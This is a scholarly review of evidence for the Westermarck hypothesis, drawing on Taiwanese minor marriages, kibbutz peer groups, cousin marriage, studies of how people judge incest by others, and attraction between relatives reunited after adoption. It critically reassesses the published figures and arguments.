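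Fertility is an indirect measure of desire. It depends on how often a couple has sex, but also on health, nutrition, the husband's absences and the pressure to produce sons. Shor and Simchai point out that minor marriages still produced more than four children on average, and conclude that childhood association reduces attraction but does not create aversion. This is a fair criticism of the word "aversion", but couples in these families were under great pressure to have sons and could have had four children even if they disliked sex with each other. Low fertility can show that something reduced sex within these marriages, but not how the couples felt about it.

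### Ill-treatment, low status and poor health

Critics have offered several explanations that don't involve growing up together. The adoption might have traumatised the girl, or the family might have treated her harshly and favoured its son, so that she came to resent him. Major marriages also brought more prestige, ceremony and property, while neighbours ridiculed minor ones. Shor and Simchai note that Wolf considered these explanations and rejected them. His later tables give good grounds for rejecting them, though they do not rule out every alternative explanation.

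Low status is the easiest explanation to rule out, because girls adopted at nine entered the same despised form of marriage as girls adopted in infancy, yet their fertility was 44% higher. Poor health might explain low fertility, but not why these women had more affairs. Adopted girls in Taiwan also do not seem to have died at higher rates than other girls, although survival is a coarse measure of health.

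Ill-treatment is harder to rule out, because a girl who arrived as a baby had more years to suffer it. But if it were the cause, the boy's age should not matter much. Among girls who arrived before their first birthday, fertility stayed between 179 and 212 for husbands up to seven years older, jumped to 238 for husbands eight years older, and fell again at larger gaps, where there are few marriages. The rate was about 209 for all husbands at least eight years older, compared with 185 for the rest, a modest difference. Girls in the two groups had the same status and presumably much the same treatment, but those with the older husbands would have spent less time playing with them, because the boys were already at school when the girls arrived.

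Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, reports another objection, from the anthropologist Dwight Read. According to Read, the families raised the pair as brother and sister and told them otherwise only when the marriage was due, so marrying meant breaking the incest taboo. This explanation predicts the same pattern as Westermarck's hypothesis, because a girl who arrived as a baby could believe that the boy was her brother, while a girl who arrived at nine would know that he was not. Read's explanation depends on how many families kept the secret. Wolf describes the girls as "little daughters-in-law", a customary name that would have made the secret hard to keep.

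The evidence on adultery may be biased because it came from relatives and neighbours who knew which marriages were minor ones. Those who expected the wives in these marriages to be unfaithful may have been more likely to report that they were.

### The younger partner's age

The sexologist Havelock Ellis suggested that childhood association inhibits women more than men. Wolf could test this because some couples adopted a girl before they had a son, often believing that this would help them have one. In these marriages, which made up about 5% of the total, the husband was the baby and the wife the older child. If Ellis was right, the girl's age when the boy was born should have affected fertility, but it had no consistent effect. Fertility was low whether she was a newborn or a child of four, at 193 overall, compared with 180 where the wife was the baby and the husband the small child. Wolf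 concluded that the two sexes are equally sensitive, and that the effect depends on the age of the younger partner when they meet.

This left him with what he called a dilemma. When the wife was younger than her husband, the strength of the aversion depended on her age and not his, which suggests the aversion was mostly hers. But wives in these families had so little power that they could hardly have refused their husbands or denied the household the grandsons it wanted, so the husbands must have felt the aversion too.

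Wolf considered three explanations. Children drift into same-sex groups from about their third year, so the younger child's age might determine how long a pair played together before they separated. Or children nursed by the same woman might come to smell alike and so find each other sexually unattractive, although this would not explain why a girl who arrived after the age of three was affected at all. Wolf preferred an explanation based on attachment, the young child's tendency to cling to someone stronger and more capable. On this account, the younger child becomes attached to the older one, who responds by giving care, and both dispositions evolved to exclude sexual interest.

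Lieberman's *Rethinking the Taiwanese Minor Marriage Data* (2009) reanalyses these marriages as evidence that the mind uses several cues to kinship in regulating inbreeding avoidance. Her earlier model, with its two cues of maternal perinatal association (MPA) and coresidence, can be applied to Wolf's figures as follows:

- **The wife arrives as a baby.** The boy sees his own mother nurse her, so he has MPA whatever his age. The girl has no such cue, but she lives with him for her whole childhood. Both should feel a strong aversion, and his age should make no difference.
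- **The wife arrives after infancy.** The boy does not see his mother nurse her, and both partners have fewer years together. Aversion should weaken with each year that her arrival is delayed.
- **The wife is there when the husband is born.** She sees the woman who is raising her nurse him, and he lives with her from birth. Her age at adoption should make no difference.

Wolf's figures fit all three cases, and the model removes his dilemma because it gives the husband his own reason to feel aversion. The model does not explain why fertility rose when the husband was eight or more years older, since a boy of that age can also see his mother nursing a baby. Girls adopted after weaning would provide a further test. Their husbands should also have relied on coresidence, so the husband's age should matter, but Wolf examined it only for girls adopted as infants. He also noted that the registers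 record infant deaths and adoptions, so researchers could estimate whether a woman was producing milk when she took in her son's future wife. That would show which boys were likely to have seen their mother nurse the girl.

### The kibbutz children's houses

A kibbutz is a rural Israeli community whose members own property in common. Until the early 1980s, most kibbutzim also raised children communally. From birth, children of about the same age lived together in a children's house under a trained caregiver, and spent only two to four hours each afternoon with their parents. They ate, washed, studied and slept with their peers. A group typically had about 15 children, and its membership changed little from their birth until they were 18.

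The kibbutzim seemed to offer a cleaner test than Taiwan because nobody arranged these children's marriages. According to a Pearson textbook, an early study by the sociologist Yonina Talmon covered 125 couples in three kibbutzim and found none in which both partners had grown up from birth in the same peer group. Joseph Shepher then examined 2,769 married couples from 211 kibbutzim, who included 97.5% of the second-generation adults from the communal system. Only 14 couples came from the same peer group. Shepher argued that a form of negative imprinting, complete by the age of six, had made other members of the same peer group sexually uninteresting to each other.

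Accounts of those 14 couples differ. According to the abstract of Shepher's 1971 paper, reproduced in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, there were no marriages within peer groups, presumably because he did not count couples who had joined the same group late. Shor and Simchai report that none of the 14 couples had been together throughout their first six years, which many retellings wrongly turn into the claim that none had been together before six. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, takes the details from Shepher's own table. Eight couples joined the same group after the age of six, four between three and six, and two before three, so six of the 14 had shared a group for part of their first six years.

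Whether 14 is a small number depends on how many such marriages one would expect if nobody avoided their peers. Shepher calculated that about 4% of marriages, or about 110 couples, should have been within small peer groups. According to Shor, John Hartung reanalysed the data and found that the observed rate was close to chance after allowing for the other partners available. The expected number depends heavily on how many possible partners people had. Members of the groups that Shor and Simchai later studied had on average 6.4 peers of the opposite sex. As a rough calculation, if people had chosen at random from about 1,300 possible partners, around 0.5% would have married one of those peers, which is 14 of the 2,769 marriages. Most young people from kibbutzim served in the army before they married, so they may well have met that many possible partners.

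However, people do not choose spouses at random. They usually marry someone they know, and these young people knew few others as well as their peers. But women also tend to prefer somewhat older men, which would reduce marriages between classmates even without any aversion. Hartung's objection therefore makes Shepher's count much weaker evidence of aversion, but it does not show that desire between peers was normal. Marriage rates are also an imperfect measure of desire, since a person may be strongly attracted to someone they never marry.

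Shepher also maintained that parents would have welcomed such marriages, so a taboo could not explain their rarity. Shor finds that the only evidence for this is a humorous remark by one parent. Earlier observers described social pressure against such relationships. Talmon wrote that the peer group discouraged exclusive friendships and love affairs, Melford Spiro that the school authorities opposed sex between students, and A. I. Rabin that the prohibitions resembled the taboo between brother and sister. The kibbutz evidence therefore separates the effects of childhood association and social rules less clearly than its reputation suggests. The evidence from Taiwan separates them better, because families there demanded the marriage.

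### What kibbutz members said they felt

In 2006, Shor and Simchai asked people raised on kibbutzim how they felt about the peers they grew up with, which Shepher had not done. They interviewed 32 men and 28 women from 22 kibbutzim, aged 24 to 70, all of whom had lived with their peers from birth to at least age six. A third reported strong attraction to at least one of those peers, another 20% reported moderate attraction, and about 43% felt indifferent. Only two people, both women, described any aversion.

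Twenty-four of the 32 men had been attracted to a peer, compared with 8 of the 28 women. Many women said that boys of their own age had seemed immature. Only three of the 60 had had full consensual intercourse with a peer. When asked why they had felt no attraction or had not acted on it, half mentioned the risk of damaging the group, and only 10 said that their peers had been like siblings. Shor and Simchai argue that sexual avoidance in kibbutzim comes mainly from social cohesion. A love affair in a small group that nobody can leave threatens relations among all its members, so they suppress the desire or never develop it.

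Cohesion is hard to separate from Westermarck's idea, however. Interviewees from cohesive groups often described their relationships as like those of siblings, and Westermarck predicted that people who feel like siblings would not desire each other. The 53% figure is also hard to interpret, because Shor and Simchai counted anyone who had been attracted to a single peer. If attraction to each peer were independent, a person with 6.4 peers of the opposite sex would need only an 11% chance of being attracted to each one to have a 53% chance of being attracted to at least one. That 11% might be much lower than the chance for other acquaintances, or about the same. Shor and Simchai did not ask about other acquaintances systematically, though some interviewees who reported moderate attraction said it was weaker than what they felt for outsiders.

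Alexandra Maryanski, Stephen Sanderson and Raymond Russell replied in 2012 that the interviews support Westermarck. By the 1970s, they argued, many kibbutz children slept at home and were in something closer to ordinary day care, and the passionate recollections came mostly from people of 35 or under. Shor and Simchai (2012), in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim*, answered that they had excluded anyone who slept at home before the age of six. They also quoted two 40-year-olds and a 63-year-old who had been attracted to peers. In their view, the older members were more reserved because the kibbutzim of their youth had been puritanical. Older members grew up under stricter rules and, in all likelihood, in closer groups, so the difference between generations doesn't show which of the two mattered.

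In *Kinship on the Kibbutz*, Lieberman and Lobel (2012) used written questionnaires to ask 49 people in two samples how they would feel about kissing or having sex with each opposite-sex peer, on a scale from −10 (strong aversion) to 10 (strong attraction). The men's averages were −2.05 and −1.39. Men who had lived with a female peer for longer found her less attractive, as Westermarck would predict, but women found the idea of sex with a male peer more appealing the longer they had lived with him. Only the men's answers support the Westermarck hypothesis, although Lieberman and Lobel present their results as support for it, and there were few people of either sex.

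Shor argues that the two studies conflict less than they appear to. The interviews he and Simchai conducted covered people's whole lives, especially adolescence, while the questionnaire asked about current feelings, often years after the group had separated and sometimes after the person had married someone else. The questionnaire also combined each person's ratings, so a man who wanted one classmate and disliked the thought of five others would score as mildly averse. The standard deviations of 5.85 and 6.76 are large enough that some of the men must have been neutral or attracted. Neither study asked about people who had grown up elsewhere, so the slightly negative averages have no baseline.

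Of these measures, only self-reports concern desire directly, but interviewees may have forgotten or reinterpreted what they felt at 15, or said what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear. Shor and Simchai reply that attraction to peers was frowned on, so people were more likely to hide it than invent it. This is plausible for older members, but less so for men who grew up after the sexual revolution, when admitting to such fantasies carried little stigma.

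In both studies, kibbutz members objected far more to sex between a brother and sister than to sex between classmates. On Lieberman and Lobel's scale, where 1 was most wrong and 10 least wrong, sibling sex averaged 3.76 and classmate sex 8.86. Yet kibbutz children spent much more time with their classmates than with their siblings. Shor takes this as evidence that the incest taboo has more influence than childhood proximity, and for moral judgements he is probably right. Lieberman and Lobel suspected that people exaggerated their disgust at sibling incest to seem normal. The kinship-index model could explain part of the difference, because an older child may have seen their mother breastfeeding a younger sibling on afternoon visits, a cue that classmates lacked. Most kibbutz mothers breastfed for a few months, but nobody measured whether their older children saw it, and Shor thinks that children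 seldom saw their mothers with a newborn.

### Is there a sensitive period?

Lieberman and colleagues could not tell from their sibling data whether the Westermarck effect depends on a sensitive period in early childhood. Shepher put the end of this period at age six, but he chose that age after seeing the data on his 14 couples. Luo points out that the same table could equally support a limit of three, since 12 of the couples came together only after age three. Fourteen couples are too few to decide between the two limits.

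Wolf, whose evidence is far more extensive, concluded that association before the age of three is particularly inhibiting and that any association beginning before ten has a substantial effect. Whether his table supports a special early period depends on the measure used. If aversion simply grew with the number of years together, one would expect both measures to rise steadily with the girl's age at adoption. Births per 1,000 years of marriage instead rise by 44 as that age goes from under one to three, or about 15 a year, and by only 37 over the next six years, or about 6 a year. The fertility/divorce index rises almost steadily, by 45 over the same early ages (15 a year) and by 81 from three to nine (13.5 a year).

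The bend disappears because divorce did not vary with age at adoption in the same way as fertility. The gap between the two columns implies about 12 divorces per 1,000 years of marriage for girls adopted before the age of five, and about four for those adopted at eight or nine. The choice of five births per divorce is arbitrary, and a smaller number would bring back some of the bend. Even a real bend would not prove a sensitive period. A boy could have seen his mother nurse his future wife only if she arrived very young, and his response to that cue could explain the steeper rise in the first two or three years.

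Luo looked for a sensitive period among Chinese students. Of 1,163 surveyed, 322 had exactly one sibling, of the opposite sex. They read a story about an adult brother and sister who begin a consensual sexual relationship, and rated how disgusting they found it and how comfortable they would feel with the pair. The two ratings made up a score from 2 to 14. Luo expected people less than three years apart in age from their sibling to be the most averse, since the two would have been small children at the same time.

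Men without MPA, mostly younger brothers, scored 9.85 if their sister was within three years of their own age and 7.15 if the gap was larger. Controlling for years of coresidence reduced this association but did not remove it. The age gap made no significant difference in the other three groups, which were men with MPA and women with or without it. Luo had predicted this pattern, arguing that MPA overrides early coresidence and that women are sensitive to living with a brother at any age.

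The result is interesting, but the test is weak. A younger brother normally lives with his sister from birth whatever the age gap, so all the men in that group had spent their first three years with their sisters. The gap determines how old the sister was then and how much they would have played together. The group contained only 75 men, Luo tried five cut-offs for the age gap, and the tests were one-tailed. The finding fits better with Wolf's observation that husbands eight or more years older showed less aversion. Both findings suggest that the closeness of the contact matters, but neither shows that the contact has to happen before a certain age.

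### Cousins who grow up together

In Morocco, where Westermarck did fieldwork after publishing his hypothesis, cousins who had slept in the same room as children found each other less appealing as spouses. Justine McCabe found a similar pattern in a Lebanese village in the 1970s, where men often married their father's brother's daughter. These cousins were in and out of each other's homes from birth and ate and slept together. According to Shor and Simchai, their marriages produced 23% fewer children than other marriages in the village and ended in divorce four times as often.

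Unlike partners in minor marriages, married cousins are genetic relatives, normally with r = 1/8, and their children suffer some inbreeding depression. A few lost pregnancies or early deaths could therefore reduce the number of children without any loss of desire. This would not affect the divorce figure unless couples parted because their children had died. Comparing cousins who grew up together with cousins who grew up apart would separate the effect of inbreeding from that of reduced desire.

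The Karo Batak of North Sumatra consider a man's mother's brother's daughter his ideal wife, along with some more distant cousins on the same side, and call such a pair *impal*. Yet only 4% of the marriages in one ethnographic survey were between *impal*, and many Karo say they are averse to the idea. Kushnick and Fessler (2011), in *Karo Batak Cousin Marriage, Cosocialization, and the Westermarck Hypothesis*, asked whether growing up together could explain this. They had no record of which children had lived together, so they estimated it from where couples settled after marriage.

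A boy and his mother's brother's daughter grow up in the same village only if his mother and her brother both stayed in their home village after marrying. In data from the early 2000s, 27% of couples came from the same village and settled there, 17% settled in the wife's village and 40% in the husband's. This means 44% of wives and 67% of husbands stayed in their home village, and multiplying the two gives a 29% chance that the cousins grew up in the same village. Data from the 1960s give 42%. For the more distant type of *impal*, the figures are 13% in the early 2000s and 20% in the 1960s.

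Kushnick and Fessler combine the two types of *impal* and estimate the chance that a pair grew up together at 38% in the recent data and 54% in the older data. But their formula gives the chance that at least one of two pairs grew up together. If both types are equally common, as they assume, the chance for any one pair is the average of the two types, 21% in the recent data and 31% in the older data. The correction strengthens their conclusion that most *impal* did not share a childhood, so the Westermarck effect alone cannot explain why so few marry.

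They propose that culture extends the effect. They estimate that between 62% and 78% of Karo grew up in the same village as at least one *impal*. If enough of them came to see these cousins as like siblings, this could become a general belief that people also applied to cousins they hardly knew. The idea is close to Westermarck's account of how taboos begin. It remains a conjecture, because people who live in the same village have much less close contact than people who share a home, and because nobody has calculated how many *impal* would marry if they felt no aversion. A man has only a few such cousins, and some will be the wrong age or already married, so even a widely shared ideal of marrying an *impal* might account for only a minority of marriages.

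## Does living with a brother or sister change how people judge incest by others?

Kushnick and Fessler's idea about the Karo depends on Westermarck's claim that a personal aversion to incest leads people to condemn it in others. If he was right, people who lived with a sibling of the opposite sex should judge incest between strangers more harshly than people who did not. Two Californian teams tested this independently in the early 2000s by asking students about incest between other people.

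### Why ask about strangers?

Asking people about their own relatives works badly because so many choose the strongest possible rating. Fessler and Navarrete (2004), in *Third-party attitudes toward sibling incest*, report that they met this problem when they asked students to imagine sex with a close family member. Students may also have exaggerated their reactions to seem normal. A woman with a brother pictures a real man, while an only child has to invent one, so they are not answering the same question. A story about strangers gives everyone the same case to judge.

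The method assumes that people react to other people's incest partly as if it were their own. Fessler and Navarrete call this "egocentric empathy". For example, someone who watches a baby happily eat faeces feels disgust, although the baby feels none. Because onlookers don't taste or smell anything, their disgust should be milder than disgust at their own act, and fewer of them should reach the top of the scale. If the assumption is wrong, finding no link between childhood and judgement is only weak evidence about personal aversion.

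### The ranking study

In 2003, Lieberman and colleagues analysed how 186 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara had ranked 19 acts by moral wrongness. They apparently used the same rankings again in 2007. The acts included smoking cannabis, child molestation, a husband killing his wife, sibling sex and sibling marriage, and each student's score was the average rank of the last two. For the 112 students with an opposite-sex sibling, the researchers added up the years spent living with each such sibling before age 18, so a man who had lived with two older sisters throughout his childhood had a total of 36 years.

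The number of these years correlated at .29 with how wrong the students judged sibling incest to be. The correlation was .24 for the years before age ten alone. The table shows how the .29 correlation changed as the researchers controlled for other differences between students.

| Controlling for | All (112) | Men (46) | Women (66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .29 | .40 | .23 |
| Sexual orientation | .29 | .39 | .23 |
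| Stated relatedness to siblings | .23 | .37 | .18 |
| Parents' attitudes to sex | .32 | .48 | .21 |
| Own attitudes to sex | .29 | .39 | .24 |
| Number of opposite-sex siblings | .28 | .36 | .24 |

The correlations barely change, except that the women's falls to .18 when stated relatedness is added to the model and is no longer significant, even on a one-tailed test. Relatedness and coresidence are hard to separate because they correlated at .71 across 157 sibling pairs. In a model containing all the variables, coresidence was the only significant predictor, but it explained 11% of the variation in judgements.

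Students who had lived with their opposite-sex siblings placed sibling incest about two ranks higher than those who had never done so (11.5 against 9.4), but the published means and test statistic imply that only about 11 people were in the group who had never done so. A more interesting result comes from the 13 students who had only step- or adoptive siblings of the opposite sex. Among them, the correlation between years together and moral condemnation was .61, even though they knew that they were unrelated to their siblings, who would not have resembled them in face or smell. With only 13 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly .09 to .87, so the true correlation could be almost negligible or very strong.

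For men, years spent living with a sister after age ten predicted condemnation of incest even after controlling for the earlier years (.37). For women, the later years added almost nothing (.03). Lieberman and colleagues explain this by the unequal harm that inbreeding does to each sex. A woman who conceives a child with her brother loses a pregnancy and years of care, while her brother may lose little. They argue that she should therefore treat a boy as a brother on slight evidence and may have decided by age ten, while a man keeps revising his judgement of whether a girl is his sister, to avoid ruling out a possible mate. The explanation is plausible, but a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a sex difference this large about 7 or 8 times in 100.

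### The story about an incestuous couple

Fessler and Navarrete gave 233 students at the University of California, Los Angeles a story about an adult brother and sister who share a home to save money, begin a consensual sexual relationship and pose as husband and wife. The neighbours find out, and the police arrest the couple. Students rated their disgust and how comfortable they would feel living near or working with the pair, then proposed a prison sentence and a fine. The researchers combined these answers into one score, which ran from about 1 to 10.

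Women with a brother scored 0.91 points higher than women without one, a little under half a standard deviation. Men with a sister scored 0.67 points higher than men without one, a little under a third of a standard deviation. As in the ranking study, full siblings and step-siblings had the same effect. Each additional sister raised men's scores further, but additional brothers had no significant effect on women's.

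Women were harsher than men overall, averaging 5.31 against 4.63. Fessler and Navarrete report that this difference remained significant after they controlled for general attitudes to sex and crime. But the t value they print, 1.44, corresponds to a P value of about .15 in a sample of this size, so either the t value is a misprint or the difference is not reliable.

They also used age gaps to look for a sensitive period in early childhood. Siblings born a year apart spend more of their early years playing together than siblings born five years apart, so a small gap should produce stronger aversion. Younger siblings have had the older one around since birth, so they should be more averse than older siblings. Both predictions would also hold if only the total amount of contact mattered, so Fessler and Navarrete count only negative results as informative about a sensitive period.

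In both sexes, aversion did not differ between people with older siblings and people with younger ones. The age gap had no effect among women. Among men, aversion fell by about 0.01 points for each month of age difference, so a five-year gap would cancel most of the effect of having a sister. Luo suggested that the similar pattern among Chinese men without MPA could be explained without a sensitive period. A boy born within three years of his sister may have seen their mother still caring for her as a small child, which would be a late form of the same cue. Luo proposed testing this with orphans who grew up with an older sister but no mother figure.

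### Where the two Californian studies disagree

The effect of a sibling was larger for men in the ranking study and larger for women in the story study, though neither sex difference was statistically reliable. The two results may also be compatible, because Lieberman and colleagues measured years of living with a sibling, while Fessler and Navarrete mainly compared people who had an opposite-sex sibling with people who had none. If women become averse to sibling incest after relatively little contact with a brother, having one would matter a great deal, but the number of years with him would matter fairly little.

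The teams disagree more seriously about culture. Lieberman and colleagues found that students' own attitudes to sex had no correlation with their ranking of incest (.02), and that their parents' attitudes had only a weak one, which disappeared after controlling for coresidence. They concluded that moral feelings about incest come from a different system than the one that handles culturally transmitted values. Fessler and Navarrete found that attitudes to sex, crime and punishment were the strongest predictor of reactions to the story. This is partly a result of their measure, because someone who favours harsh punishment in general will also propose a longer sentence for the couple. But their objection to the 2003 conclusion is sound. A student can be relaxed about premarital sex and still have learned that incest is wrong, so asking about sexual permissiveness reveals little about how far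 culture shapes this judgement. The students who had never lived with an opposite-sex sibling also ranked sibling incest about halfway up a list that ended with murder and child molestation, so they must have learned most of that disapproval in some other way.

John Hartung and Allen Johnson suggested a different explanation to Fessler and Navarrete. They argued that parents have a reason to teach their children that incest is wrong if they have both sons and daughters, but not if they have only sons. This would also explain why condemnation rose only with years spent with opposite-sex siblings. Hartung also expected parents to lecture their sons more than their daughters. Fessler and Navarrete replied that the effect in their data was, if anything, larger in women. In the ranking study it was larger in men, as Hartung would expect. Neither study recorded what parents had said about incest,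 which would have tested the explanation more directly.

### Later studies of who objects to what

Lespiau and Kaminski (2016), in *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, studied 140 women recruited through a mailing list of graduate students in Toulouse. Each read a story about two consenting adults who have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception. The researchers varied whether the story involved the participant herself, her sibling or a stranger, and whether the pair were siblings, an uncle or aunt with a niece or nephew, or cousins. Participants rated their reactions from 0 to 100.

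Coresidence did not have the effects expected from the Californian studies. Each extra year with a sister raised the odds of a stronger disgust rating by 8%, while the 3% increase for each year with a brother was not significant. More years with a sister were also associated with harsher moral judgements, and the same link for brothers narrowly missed significance (P = .052). The confidence intervals for sisters and brothers overlap heavily, so the data do not show that sisters matter more, but they do conflict with the 2003 finding that years with a same-sex sibling make no difference. Lespiau and Kaminski suggest that women may empathise more with a sister, or care more because a sister risks more by becoming pregnant. Some participants also read about their own sister, and those who had lived with her longest may have reacted more strongly because they were closer to her. Restricting the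 analysis to stories about strangers would remove that problem but leave too few women for a useful test.

The largest study examined opposition to incest within the participant's own family. Antfolk, Lieberman and colleagues (2018), in *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs*, recruited 2,353 Finns from a random sample of addresses in the national population registry. The website showed them pairs of scenarios that named their actual relatives, such as "you having sex with Maria" and "Tom having sex with Linda", and asked which they would rather avoid. Antfolk and colleagues predicted each choice from the cost of the act to the participant's inclusive fitness:

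cost = δ × (r to one partner + r to the other)

Here δ is the share of fitness that an inbred child loses. They set it at 0.3 for the child of full siblings or of a parent and child, and proportionally lower for more distant pairs. If a man has sex with his sister, his fitness loss is 0.3 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.45, since his relatedness to himself is 1. If his brother has sex with their sister instead, the man's loss is 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.30. If the man has sex with a cousin, it is 0.075 × (1 + 0.125), or about 0.08. The formula implies that he should object more to his brother and sister having sex than to having sex with a cousin himself.

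The difference in cost correctly predicted 83.6% of 27,364 choices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was almost as high, at 82.6%, when a choice set the participant's own conduct against a sibling's, so people were not simply avoiding whichever scenario included them. This is strong evidence that opposition is graded by kinship, but weaker evidence for an evolved calculation, because a cultural rule that incest is worse the closer the kin would predict most of the same choices. Antfolk and colleagues point out that laws often punish sex between half-siblings as severely as sex between full siblings, but informal norms can make finer distinctions than the law. A sharper test would use cases where the formula and the rule predict different choices. For example, the cost to a man of his brother having sex with the brother's own daughter is 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.225, which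 is lower than the cost of his brother and sister having sex, yet few cultural rules would treat it as the lesser offence.

The formula also cannot explain why people condemn incest between strangers, because it gives a fitness cost of zero when the observer is unrelated to both partners. In an earlier experiment, *Fitness costs predict inbreeding aversion* (2012), Antfolk, Lieberman and Pekka Santtila found that participants felt less disgust at incest between strangers than at incest involving themselves or their relatives, as the theory predicts. But their disgust at incest between strangers still rose with how closely the two were related to each other.

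All these studies measure opinions about imagined acts. Researchers know very little about the risk factors for actual sibling incest, according to *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* (2024), so it is unclear whether people who judge incest by others leniently also feel little aversion to committing it themselves.

### From "I would not" to "nobody may"

Lieberman and colleagues offered two possible reasons why a mechanism for avoiding one's own incest might make people condemn other people's. The first is that ancestral groups were small, so most people whose behaviour anyone could influence were relatives, and interfering would have protected one's inclusive fitness. The second is that condemnation could be a by-product of the personal aversion. Fessler and Navarrete reject the first suggestion, because a mechanism that distinguishes siblings from cousins so well should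 not respond to fictional strangers as if they were kin. They accept the second and try to explain why natural selection did not remove such a harmful side effect. Disgust probably evolved to protect people from infection, and someone who eats contaminated food also endangers the neighbours, so objecting to other people's disgusting acts was an advantage. When disgust later came to regulate sex as well, people also objected to other people's sexual behaviour.

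The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1983 that no such account can work, because the aversion and the taboo have different objects. People feel the aversion towards those they grew up with, related or not, whereas the taboo forbids sex between siblings, wherever they grew up. No society forbids marrying a childhood companion as such. The taboo therefore cannot be what Williams called a mere "raising to consciousness" of the aversion. Cofnas (2020), in *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?*, adds a problem raised by Wolf, that the aversion concerns only one's own conduct while the taboo covers everybody's. A strong personal wish does not normally produce a rule that everyone must share it. For example, most parents favour their own children, yet many societies have rules against nepotism.

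Sesardic, in *From Genes to Incest Taboos*, replies that Williams confuses what causes the aversion with how people understand it. Childhood contact may trigger a man's indifference to his sister, but when he tries to make sense of the feeling he will think of her as his sister, not as someone he spent his early years with, so the rule he endorses will be about sisters. Cofnas objects that "sister" is the obvious category only because norms about siblings already exist, and that early humans might as easily have thought in terms of childhood companions. His objection seems the weaker argument, since a child who has watched its mother give birth to and nurse a baby hardly needs a norm to notice that they have the same mother. Cofnas grants that people would easily have recognised mothers and their offspring.

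Sesardic's reply does not help with Wolf's problem, and the evidence that disgust turns into condemnation is weak. In one experiment, participants under a hypnotic suggestion to feel disgust at a certain word judged a student's innocent behaviour more harshly when the description contained that word. But their average rating was 14 out of 100, compared with 2.7 without the word, so they still thought the behaviour essentially harmless. People find many things disgusting but not immoral, such as picking one's nose in private. Moral judgement may also cause disgust. Royzman, Leeman and Sabini (2008), in *You make me sick*, found support for the idea that judging sibling incest immoral can bring on nausea and loss of appetite. In the Toulouse study, negative emotions were stronger when the story involved the participant or her sibling than when it involved strangers (43 and 40 out of 100, against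 31), but moral judgements did not differ significantly. How wrong the women thought the act was depended on how closely the pair were related, as one would expect if they were applying a general rule.

The anthropologist William Durham objected that growing up together appeared to reduce desire in Taiwan, Lebanon and the kibbutzim, yet no prohibition followed. Sesardic answers that researchers chose these places because they lacked a taboo, which would have offered another explanation for the aversion. He is right about the logic, but it means that these cases can support only the existence of the aversion, not the claim that it produces a rule. Cofnas notes that in one of Lieberman and Lobel's kibbutz samples, people who had lived longer with their classmates judged sex between classmates slightly more wrong, while in the other they judged it no more wrong.

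Cofnas prefers the explanation that people noticed close relatives had sickly children. A disabled child could burden a whole band of hunter-gatherers, so everyone had a reason to object, and the rule against incest would be about kin. This explanation avoids the problems that Williams and Wolf raised, and Durham found that many societies recognise the danger. Cultural rules also vary more than one would expect if they came from an instinct. Commoners in Roman Egypt married their siblings for at least two and a half centuries, and Zoroastrian authorities encouraged such marriages for much longer.

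Recognising the harm of incest does not explain why Californian students condemned strangers' incest more if they had lived longer with a brother or sister. Fessler and Navarrete propose that people absorb the prohibition from their culture to varying degrees, and that those who grew up with an opposite-sex sibling add their own disgust to it. The clearest test would be in a society with no rule against sibling marriage. If people there who had lived longer with a sibling still disapproved more strongly of other people's sibling marriages, they could not have learned the disapproval from a taboo.

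## Are relatives who were separated in childhood attracted to each other?

Relatives separated by adoption in infancy are kin, and usually know it when they meet, but unlike unrelated children who grow up together, they never received the cues of kinship. The kinship-index model predicts that a man who never lived with his sister and never saw their mother care for her will feel no particular sexual aversion to her when they meet at 30. John Tooby, one of the model's authors, said in a University of California, Santa Barbara news article that siblings who had lived apart for a long time had missed the cues the brain uses, which might explain why some feel an inclination towards incest.

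The model predicts only that the aversion will be missing. The man should find his sister about as attractive as any other woman of her age and looks, and people don't fall in love with most strangers they meet. Explaining unusually strong attraction requires a second assumption, that people prefer partners who resemble them. But if the mind treats a similar face as a sign of kinship, resemblance should make reunited relatives less attractive to each other. Experiments with altered photographs, such as those by Fraley and Marks that the British Psychological Society describes, are compatible with either effect.

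Some researchers believe that people prefer similar partners because children learn what a desirable partner looks like from the parents who raise them, a process called sexual imprinting. If so, an adopted child would learn from its adoptive parents and have no reason to prefer its biological relatives. Rantala (2011) reviewed the research on sexual imprinting and the Westermarck effect in humans, and judged the evidence for both fairly weak.

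The philosopher Robert Wilson thinks that separated relatives could provide better evidence than Taiwan or the kibbutzim, where a shared childhood came with other possible causes of sexual indifference. He argues in *Incest, Incest Avoidance, and Attachment* that the aversion comes from "care-based attachment", a bond that forms over years of feeding, comforting, protection and play. This account applies to parents and children as well as siblings, and it predicts that the aversion will be absent where the bond never formed. But Wilson calls the evidence only potentially decisive, because most of it comes from newspapers, internet support groups and memoirs.

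### Adoption reunions and "genetic sexual attraction"

The term "genetic sexual attraction" came from adoption counselling, not research. According to BioEdge, an American counsellor, Barbara Gonyo, coined it in the 1980s. The name implies that shared genes cause the attraction, but nobody has shown this. The attraction could equally come from resemblance, the emotional force of the reunion, or the lack of a shared childhood.

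People who describe the experience generally say the feelings were strong, unexpected and either unwelcome or confusing. Some report that only one of the two felt them. Knowing that they were related and that society forbids such relationships was evidently not enough to prevent the attraction. Wilson notes that the reports include mothers and sons, siblings of the same sex, and people past the age of having children. The last two groups have no risk of inbreeding, so they fit the idea that ordinary attraction develops when nothing has inhibited it.

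Wilson identifies only one academic study, by Maurice Greenberg and Roland Littlewood of University College London. Changes in British law had allowed adults adopted as children to trace their biological relatives, and some who did so reported incestuous feelings or relationships. Greenberg and Littlewood (1995), in *Post-adoption incest and phenotypic matching*, examined what the experience meant to these people. They described a romantic search for attachment, followed by recognising oneself in the other person. They proposed that early attachments and later phenotype matching both constrain adult sexual interests, and that personal circumstances and cultural rules reinforce the constraint.

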